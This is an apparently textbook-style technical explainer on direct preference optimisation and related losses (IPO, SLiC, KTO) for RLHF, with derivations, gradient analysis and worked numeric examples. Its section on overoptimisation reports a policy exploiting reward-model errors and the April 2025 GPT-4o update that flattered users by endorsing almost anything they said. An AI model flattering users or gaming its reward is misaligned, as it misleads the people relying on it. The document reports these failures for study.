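# Direct Preference Optimisation and Related Losses as Policy Updates in Online RLHF

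## Preference pairs, reward models and the reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of its responses are better. It suits goals that people can recognise when they compare two attempts but can't write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. Engineers usually start by fitting a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

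Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons between responses, without a reward model. They designed it for a fixed set of comparisons. In the online version, the language model keeps producing new responses, a labeller ranks them, and the same loss updates the model.

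### A language model as a policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π_θ(y|x) = log π_θ(first token | x) + log π_θ(second token | x, first token) + …

θ stands for the model's weights and π_θ for the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2026). RLHF usually treats more than one token as an action. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that many implementations treat the entire response as one action, with one score at the end.

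If the three tokens of a response have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the response has probability 0.02. Its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, −0.69 − 0.92 − 2.30 = −3.91. If training cuts the middle token's probability to 0.2, the sum drops to −4.61 and the response becomes half as likely. The change of −0.69 is the response's log-ratio, log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), where π_θ is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference policy, here the model before training. Small changes per token add up over a long response. Multiplying every token's probability by 1.01 in a 200-token response gives a log-ratio of about 2 and makes the response about seven times as likely.

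A pretrained model continues text, so when asked for the capital of France, it might produce more questions about capitals instead of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by training the model on example prompts x and good responses y. It minimises −log π_θ(y|x) over only the response tokens. Lambert says the early recipe used about 10,000 examples and the 2024 recipe for Tülu 3, an open model family, used about a million. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy of that model usually serves as the reference policy π_ref.

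### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label showing which is better. The preferred response is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one tells the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

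Human labellers often compare two responses on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for ties. Training usually uses only which response was preferred, so a slight edge in clarity counts as much as the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one. Builders of datasets such as UltraFeedback start from ratings of individual responses and pair the highest-rated one with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

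The preference label can come from a person, a language model acting as judge or, in mathematics, an automatic checker that pairs a correct answer with a wrong one. The label is relative whatever its source. If both responses are wrong, y_w is the less bad one.

To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF relies on a statistical model from 1952 named after Bradley and Terry. It gives each response a hidden score r and sets

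P(y_w preferred) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the first response wins with probability 0.82. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same probability. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, and adding the same constant to all of those scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

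Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a labeller perceives each score plus independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, then picks the larger total. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, however, real preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can become intransitive when the choices are complex. No set of scores can represent a labeller who reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore a useful approximation, and any method that assumes it inherits its errors.

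### The two-stage loop

The first stage fits the reward model. This is normally a language model, often a copy of the fine-tuned one, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Training minimises

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

over the preference pairs. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.70 if the labeller chose the other. The gradient on the score difference is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly move it most. Lambert notes that practitioners usually make a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

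In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample one or more responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Compute each response's log-ratio against π_ref and subtract β times that log-ratio from the score. A response with score 1.2 and log-ratio 3 keeps 0.9 when β is 0.1.
4. Compare the result with what the policy typically earns on that prompt. The difference is the advantage.
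5. Adjust the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Then return to step 1 with the updated policy.

The update in step 5 is a policy gradient, which is the advantage multiplied by the gradient of log π_θ(y|x). Ordinary backpropagation cannot carry gradients from the score back to the weights because the policy samples discrete tokens in between.

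Three algorithms for this stage are often compared with DPO. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a value network to predict at each token how well the response will score, and it clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities to discourage large policy changes on a single batch. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has no value network. It samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group of responses, but it subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping. Lambert shows that without the division, GRPO's advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor.

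### Why the objective has a penalty

Written as one formula, the second stage maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A larger β holds the policy closer to π_ref.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, which typically came from the fine-tuned model. Further from those responses, its scores are unreliable and some are far too high, so optimising for high scores will push the policy towards the overscored responses. Second, the penalty helps keep responses diverse, since a policy that maximised expected reward alone could always answer a given prompt with its single highest-scoring response.

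A policy that collapses to always returning the same response y has a divergence of −log π_ref(y|x) from the reference policy. For a 200-token response in which the reference policy gives each token probability one half, the divergence is about 139. With β at 0.05, the penalty is about 7 points of reward, which the gain in reward will rarely offset if the reward model's scores are in single digits.

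KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction decides whose responses one has to sample. The penalty above is the reverse KL:

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), over y sampled from π_θ.

The reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, so estimating it this way requires samples from the policy. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), averages log π_ref(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x) over responses sampled from π_ref, which can be drawn once and stored. Supervised fine-tuning also minimises a forward KL, with the training data in place of π_ref. Papers use these names differently (Zeng and colleagues call the first formula "forward"), so it is safer to check the order of the two policies.

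Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and π_ref gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that puts 0.999 on one of them has a reverse KL of 0.69 and a forward KL of 2.76. As the policy approaches certainty, the reverse KL levels off at log 2, about 0.69, while the forward KL grows without limit. Forward KL penalises the policy for abandoning responses that the reference policy produces, whereas reverse KL penalises it for producing responses that the reference policy almost never does, which is the protection needed when the reward model is unreliable.

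The recommended size of the KL penalty has changed over the years. In *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert recounts that the first RLHF work on language models set a target KL and used a controller to raise or lower β to reach it. Later work typically used a small constant β. Several 2026 recipes for reasoning models and agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. Lambert and co-workers found that a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. These systems learn largely from automatic checks of whether a task succeeded, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The penalty is easier to justify when the reward is a prediction of someone's preference.

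### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when true quality falls while the training objective keeps improving. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this by splitting a preference dataset in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one and tracked its score on the other. Lambert reports that after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. The test probably understates the problem, because two reward models fitted to the same labellers' choices share those labellers' biases, and a policy that exploits a shared bias will score well on both.

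In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed almost anything users told it, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. The company withdrew the update within days. According to Lambert in *Lecture 9*, the training run had looked good on OpenAI's own metrics.

### Offline, online and on-policy

Training is offline if it uses a fixed set of pairs, and online if new responses get labels while training runs. This distinction is often confused with the one between on-policy and off-policy training, which depends on the source of the responses. On-policy responses come from the current policy, and off-policy responses come from anything else, such as another model, a person or an older checkpoint.

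Whether training is online and whether it is on-policy are separate questions. A system that keeps collecting labels on another model's responses is online but off-policy. A fixed dataset sampled from the fine-tuned model is on-policy only for the first update, because that update changes the policy. Even an online system becomes slightly off-policy if it takes several gradient steps on each batch. Lambert points out that writing on preference data often uses "on-policy" for any responses from the same family of models. Following an update step by step requires the strict sense, in which the responses come from the current policy.

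### Replacing the reinforcement learning step

A direct preference loss replaces the reinforcement learning stage and, in its basic form, removes the need to train a separate reward model. DPO replaces the reward model's score with β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, so a preference pair can train the policy by ordinary gradient descent. This requires no advantage estimate or value network. DPO still uses the reference policy and β, but in the loss on each pair rather than in a penalty averaged over the policy's own samples.

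Lambert describes the broad dispute in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* as whether RLHF needs the inner workings of reinforcement learning at all. Offline DPO is an awkward test of this because it differs from PPO both in its loss and in never training on the policy's new responses. Online DPO trains on new responses judged by a labeller, which may be a reward model. It can therefore share the same prompts, source of judgements and reference policy with PPO, so that the two methods differ only in how they use a judged response to change the weights. The question is then how this difference affects the direction of each update, the quality of the trained model, and how strongly the reference policy constrains it.

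## How the DPO loss is derived and what one update does

DPO has the same objective as the second stage of RLHF, expected reward minus β times the reverse KL from the reference policy. For any reward function, a short formula gives the policy that maximises this objective. Rafailov and colleagues invert the formula to find the reward function that would make a given policy optimal, then fit that reward function to the preference pairs. Fitting it updates the policy's own weights, so no reinforcement learning stage is needed.

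### The policy that maximises the objective

For a single prompt x, the objective is a sum over every possible response:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x)·[r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

The probabilities have to add up to 1. The derivation in *Learning When to Think* (2026) handles this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a constant that is the same for every response. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

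r(x, y) − β·(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for log π(y|x) gives log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the optimum:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

Rafailov and colleagues reach the same formula by rewriting the objective as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective.

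The formula is older than DPO. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat it as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. B has a reward of 1, and the others have a reward of 0. With β = 1, the products π_ref·exp(r/β) are 0.5, 0.815 and 0.2. Dividing each product by their sum, Z = 1.515, gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

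| Response | π_ref | Reward | π* at β = 1 | Implicit reward at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.330 | −0.416 | 0.00008 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.538 | 0.584 | 0.9999 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.132 | −0.416 | 0.00003 |

A and C have equal rewards, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 5 to 2, and both lose probability to B. A policy that always answered B would have a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of 1.20, for a total of −0.20, which is worse than the 0.30 from keeping the reference policy. The optimum scores 0.42. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always answering B drops to 0.12, and the optimum gives B more than 99.9% of the probability.

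Z is easy to compute with three responses. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^200 possible responses of 200 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum exactly. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

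The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β·log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β·[log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

The bracket is the margin h of the optimal policy, so a labeller prefers y_w with probability σ(βh). In the example, the implicit rewards of B and A are 0.584 and −0.416. Their difference is 1, which equals the true reward gap, so a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks B over A with probability σ(1) = 0.73.

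Nobody has π* in advance. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy π_θ in its place and look for the weights that make the observed labels most likely. The loss on one pair is

L = −log σ(βh), with h = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

This is the reward-model loss from the first stage of RLHF, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. Minimising it fits a reward model whose optimal policy is π_θ itself. The same cancellation also works when labellers rank several responses at once. Rafailov and colleagues derive that version from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings.

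### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

The derivation discards β·log Z(x), but Rafailov and colleagues show that the policy loses no information as a result. They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Changing the rewards in the example to 5, 6 and 5 would multiply every product π_ref·exp(r/β), and therefore Z, by the same factor. The optimal policy and the probability of any preference label would stay the same.

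Each family of equivalent reward functions has exactly one member of the form β·log(π/π_ref), provided that π_ref gives every response a probability above zero. In the example that member is −0.416, 0.584, −0.416, which is the original reward minus log Z. DPO can therefore represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences in principle. But implicit rewards are comparable only within a prompt, because each prompt has its own missing constant. A response with an implicit reward of 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with an implicit reward of 1 on another.

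### What one update does

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and here u = βh. The reference policy is frozen, so its log-probabilities have no gradient. That leaves

∇L = −βσ(−βh)·[∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction to this gradient, so the term ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) pushes the probability of the preferred response up, and the term −∇log π_θ(y_l|x) pushes the probability of the rejected response down. The factor βσ(−βh) sets the strength of both pushes. The reference policy appears only in this factor, so it affects how strongly a pair moves the policy but not in which direction.

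Training normally starts with π_θ = π_ref. Every log-ratio is then zero, every margin is zero, the loss is log 2 = 0.693, and every pair has weight β/2, however obvious or doubtful its label. The weights separate as the margins do. With β = 0.1:

| Margin h | Loss | Weight βσ(−βh) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.313 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.005 |

For two 200-token responses, the margin reaches 30 if the probability of each token rises by only about 8% in the preferred response and falls by about 7% in the rejected one.

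*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets the weight as a separate learning rate for each pair, which shrinks as the policy gets the pair right. With a larger β, this rate starts higher but falls sooner as h grows. At h = 0, the weight is 0.25 for β = 0.5 and 0.05 for β = 0.1. At h = 10, it is 0.003 for β = 0.5 and 0.027 for β = 0.1. Optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, divide each gradient by its recent size, so the constant β in front matters less in practice than the relative weights σ(−βh) gives the pairs.

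In the three-response example, the policy has one adjustable number per response, its logit, and exponentiating and normalising the logits gives the probabilities. A labeller prefers B to A. With β = 1 and a learning rate of 1, one step adds 0.5 to B's logit and subtracts 0.5 from A's. The probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.304, 0.496 and 0.200. The margin is now 1, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.313.

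A margin of 1 also happens to be correct for this pair. A second step on the same label would still raise it to 1.54, because the loss on a single label keeps falling as h grows. Disagreement between labels stops this growth. If labellers choose B 73% of the time, then at h = 1 each vote for B has weight 0.27 and each vote for A has weight 0.73, so the two pushes cancel. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that, averaged over Bradley-Terry labels, the push on a pair is proportional to σ(true reward gap) − σ(implicit reward gap), which is zero when the gaps match. When a dataset has only one label per pair, this balance has to come from similar pairs with opposite labels.

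All responses in a language model share the same weights, so an update on one pair can also change the probabilities of other responses. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses the case where a response's log-ratio is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for the prompt. An update then moves the weights in the direction of the features of y_w minus those of y_l. Features with the same value in both responses cancel. If both are equally polite but only one is correct, the pair has no direct effect on the weight for politeness.

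Because the weights are shared, an update can also make the preferred response less likely. The loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses' log-ratios, so it is the same for log-ratios of −2 and −12 as for 10 and 0, since both pairs have a margin of 10. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a run with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model in which both responses became less likely while the margin improved.

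Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, unlikelihood training, which raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) without the weight. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can always improve this objective by making the rejected response even less likely. On summarisation, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times instead of writing a summary. DPO's weight shrinks the update once the policy has separated the two responses, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it with preventing this collapse.

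### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimum if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and two further conditions hold.

One condition is that the policy must be able to express the optimum. The formula for π* treats the probability of every response as freely adjustable, but a neural network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2022 that the model may be unable to represent the optimum. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), DPO finds the RLHF policy if some setting of the weights makes the implicit reward equal to the true reward. Otherwise, the result depends on how often each pair occurs in the data, and it can be worse than the reference policy even if the labels are flawless.

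The other condition is that the dataset contains enough comparisons to link all the responses that matter. If the dataset in the example compares only A and B, any policy that makes B 1.63 times as likely as A reaches the minimum loss. The true optimum does this, but so does a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.87.

Even when every condition holds, the optimum need not favour the preferred response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the relation as

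log(π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

If the reference policy strongly favours y_l, or β is large, the reward gap may be too small to make y_w more likely than y_l. With β = 2 in the example, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.419 and B 0.414, although B has the higher reward. Yang and colleagues count such cases as failures of the equivalence. However, Z still cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, and the ratio of B's probability to A's is still higher than under the reference policy.

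### The implicit reward as a judge of new responses

A DPO-trained policy can also score responses that it did not write. The score is β times the log-ratio, summed over the response's tokens. These scores tend to rank responses less accurately than a separately trained reward model does, although in principle the two should give the same rankings because both come from the same loss and data.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the UltraFeedback dataset. The implicit reward models were typically less accurate on held-out pairs and on responses that the researchers had paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. The researchers attribute the gap to the way each model computes its score.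 An explicit reward model computes a score from its internal representation of the whole text, which may be similar for two responses with the same meaning. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one wording may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit reward model, yet the policy generated no valid routes. This can happen because the implicit reward is based on a log-ratio, which measures how much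 a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, and a response can become a thousand times more likely while still being too rare to appear in a sample.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, shows a larger gap. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO chose the better response in 55.4% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Four explicit reward models scored between 62% and 70%. Those models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the implicit form as Razin and colleagues' experiment does. It still suggests caution about letting a policy use its implicit reward to label its own new responses.

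### Computing the loss

One training step on a pair takes four operations:

1. Run the policy on the prompt with each response, and add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens.
2. Do the same with the reference policy, without tracking gradients.
3. Subtract to get the two log-ratios and the margin h, then compute −log σ(βh).
4. Backpropagate through the policy only.

DPO needs two forward passes for each response, one through the policy and one through the reference model, and it has no value network to train. Offline DPO also avoids generating text during training, which is slow.

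With a fixed dataset, the reference log-probabilities never change, so an engineer can compute them once, store two numbers per pair and remove the reference model from memory. According to Lambert, this saves half of peak memory. The saving will be smaller when the policy's gradients and optimiser state take up most of the memory, as they usually do when training updates every weight.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, lists computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance as an option, but rules it out for streamed data and for a reference policy that changes during training. Online DPO can't compute them in advance either, because the responses don't exist until the policy generates them. The *Online DPO Trainer* from the same library starts from a dataset of prompts alone. It generates responses and has a judge or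 a reward model rank them, and the reference model then has to score each one. Online DPO thus keeps the simple loss and needs no value network, but it has to generate responses during training and usually has to keep the reference model in memory.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters, always with fixed pairs. Their default settings were β = 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation), batches of 64 pairs and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after practitioners had worked out the right data and settings, in particular how low the learning rate had to be.

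In the sentiment task, the most controlled of the experiments, GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers fine-tuned the model on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to form six preference pairs per opening. They then did 22 training runs across the methods with different settings, measuring reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL, beating both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO with direct access to the classifier. Errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the second result, which suggests that PPO was not optimising the reward well. This is evidence about these implementations of PPO on a small task and doesn't establish a limit on what PPO can achieve.

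The summarisation experiment used the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Reddit posts. People had labelled preferences between summaries from a different but similarly trained model, so the responses were off-policy from the first update. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by humans. At sampling temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. DPO also lost less quality at higher temperatures. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

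Whether DPO beat PPO, and by how much, depended on the judge and the prompt it was given. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when it asked simply for the better one. Rafailov and colleagues used the prompt asking for concise summaries for their main results because it matched the human ratings more closely. Human raters agreed with one another on 65% of the DPO comparisons, so a four-point difference between two methods is modest.

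The dialogue task used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. No fine-tuned starting model was available, so the researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on the preferred responses and used the result as π_ref. After DPO, GPT-4 favoured the model's answers over the dataset's preferred responses. DPO also matched or beat a compute-heavy alternative that samples 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The only PPO model they evaluated was a public release, and they found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia. They used the best of 128 answers as a rough stand-in for PPO, so the dialogue task did not directly test DPO against a working PPO model.

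## Related losses that use the same log-ratios: IPO, SLiC, KTO and reward regression

The DPO loss depends on a preference pair only through the margin h, the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Several other losses use the same log-ratios. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) moves h towards a fixed target, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) stops increasing h once it is large enough. Reward regression sets a target for h in each pair, based on the difference between the two responses' reward scores. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't require pairs and compares each response's log-ratio with a baseline.

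### Three functions of one margin

*Cal-DPO* (2024) and *BPO* (2024), a paper on online alignment, write the pairwise losses in these forms:

- DPO: −log σ(βh)
- IPO: (h − 1/(2β))²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − βh)

On a single pair, IPO and SLiC move the weights along the same line as DPO, so the three losses differ only in how hard they push and whether they ever stop or reverse. With β = 0.1:

| Margin h | DPO loss | DPO slope | IPO loss | IPO slope | SLiC loss | SLiC slope |
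|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.313 | −0.073 | 225 | −30 | 2 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.050 | 25 | −10 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.474 | −0.038 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 0.127 | −0.012 | 225 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

A negative slope means that gradient descent raises the margin h. DPO always raises it, but more weakly as h grows. SLiC's slope is negative and constant until h reaches 1/β = 10, then zero. IPO raises the margin when it is below 1/(2β) = 5 and lowers it when it is above.

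In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trace DPO, IPO and SLiC to the logistic, squared and hinge losses, respectively, which are standard for training a yes-or-no classifier. Here the classifier predicts which response won. They show that other convex functions that slope downwards at h = 0 also give preference losses, including several that nobody had used for this purpose.

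*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) first applied SLiC to human feedback. The original hinge, max(0, δ − log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x))), has no reference policy, and δ is the required gap in log-probability. *AMaPO* (2025) explains that a supervised fine-tuning term is added to stop the model from degenerating. If the starting model already favours y_w by more than δ, the original hinge gives no gradient for that pair. The version with log-ratios starts every pair at h = 0, so every pair initially has a gradient.

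The meaning of β in squared losses varies between papers. With the formula above, β = 0.1 sets a target margin of 5. Tang and colleagues write IPO as (βh − 1)², which makes the target 10 for the same β. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses (βh − 1/2)², which keeps the target at 5 but makes the loss and its slope 100 times smaller, so a learning rate tuned for one form may not suit the other. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use an inverse parameter η = 1/β for a related squared loss, so a larger value lets the policy move further. Readers can identify most of these differences by finding the margin at which the loss is zero.

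Even with consistent formulas, the same β doesn't restrain DPO and IPO equally. Near h = 0, DPO's loss is approximately log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8, a parabola with its minimum at h = 2/β. At β = 0.1, DPO therefore starts out like IPO with a target of 20, while IPO's actual target is 5. Tang and colleagues predict that DPO needs a larger β than IPO for the same restraint.

### When one response always wins

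Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue for IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose that labellers always prefer y to y′. The Bradley-Terry model can give y a win probability of 1 only if its reward is infinitely higher. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), so it gives y′ a probability of zero for any β. The DPO loss has the same flaw because −log σ(βh) keeps falling as the margin h grows, so no finite h minimises it.

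Small samples of preference labels are often unanimous, even though people's preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer response y, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. The table shows the margin that minimises each loss for an isolated pair at β = 0.1, given the share of labels that favour y_w.

| Labels for y_w | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
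| 73% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 100% | no finite margin | 5 | 10 or more |

IPO's margin stays finite because its objective differs from DPO's. IPO maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus β times the reverse KL. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO in effect replaces that probability with its log-odds. In log-odds, raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%. In IPO, the first change adds 0.9 percentage points and the second adds 41. A win probability can't exceed 1, so IPO's reward is bounded and the KL penalty always has some effect.

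The target of 1/(2β) comes from using each pair in both orders. In the order (y_w, y_l), the label is 1 and the target for h is 1/β. In the reverse order, the label and the target are both 0. The average of (h − 1/β)² and h² is lowest at h = 1/(2β).

Azar and colleagues tested this with a uniform reference policy and three responses, using one label per pair, where A beats B and C, and B beats C. DPO converged to always choosing A for every β they tried. IPO's optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001 at β = 0.1, so β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

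Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a similar result for larger datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own adjustable parameter. Every minimum of the DPO loss then has infinite margins, for any β above zero. Some of these minima put nearly all the probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change which policies minimise the loss.

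However, training stops long before DPO's margin reaches its optimum. With plain gradient descent on an isolated pair, the margin grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Late in training, doubling the steps adds about 0.69/β, or 7 at β = 0.1, so a larger β still gives a smaller final margin. Tang and colleagues expect DPO to behave reasonably well in practice because real preferences are almost never deterministic.

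Two-stage RLHF has the same problem in principle, because a reward model that fitted unanimous labels perfectly would also need infinite scores. Azar and colleagues argue that real reward models underfit such labels, partly because engineers regularise them, and that this keeps the final policy closer to the reference policy. DPO lacks this safeguard because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

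Online training can make every preference deterministic. If a reward model scores two responses 1.01 and 1.00, the first should win barely more than half the time under the Bradley-Terry model, but it wins every time if the labeller always picks the higher score. DPO's derivation then no longer applies, even if the reward model is a perfect Bradley-Terry model. Sampling new pairs at each step doesn't fix this, because similar pairs will keep getting the same label. Drawing the label at random, so that the higher-scoring response wins with probability σ(score gap), would restore a finite optimum but make the labels noisier.

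IPO's finite target can leave a pair ranked wrongly even when the loss is zero. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference policy favours y_l by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability. For example, if the reference policy favours y_l by 8 and the target is 5, the trained policy is still about 20 times as likely to produce y_l as y_w. IPO also sets the same target for a narrow win as for a clear one, although comparisons with other responses can distinguish the two cases.

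### KTO: one response at a time

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for responses labelled individually as good or bad. This suits feedback from thumbs-up buttons and from automatic checkers, which may mark every response to a prompt wrong and so leave no good response to pair with a bad one. The loss is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

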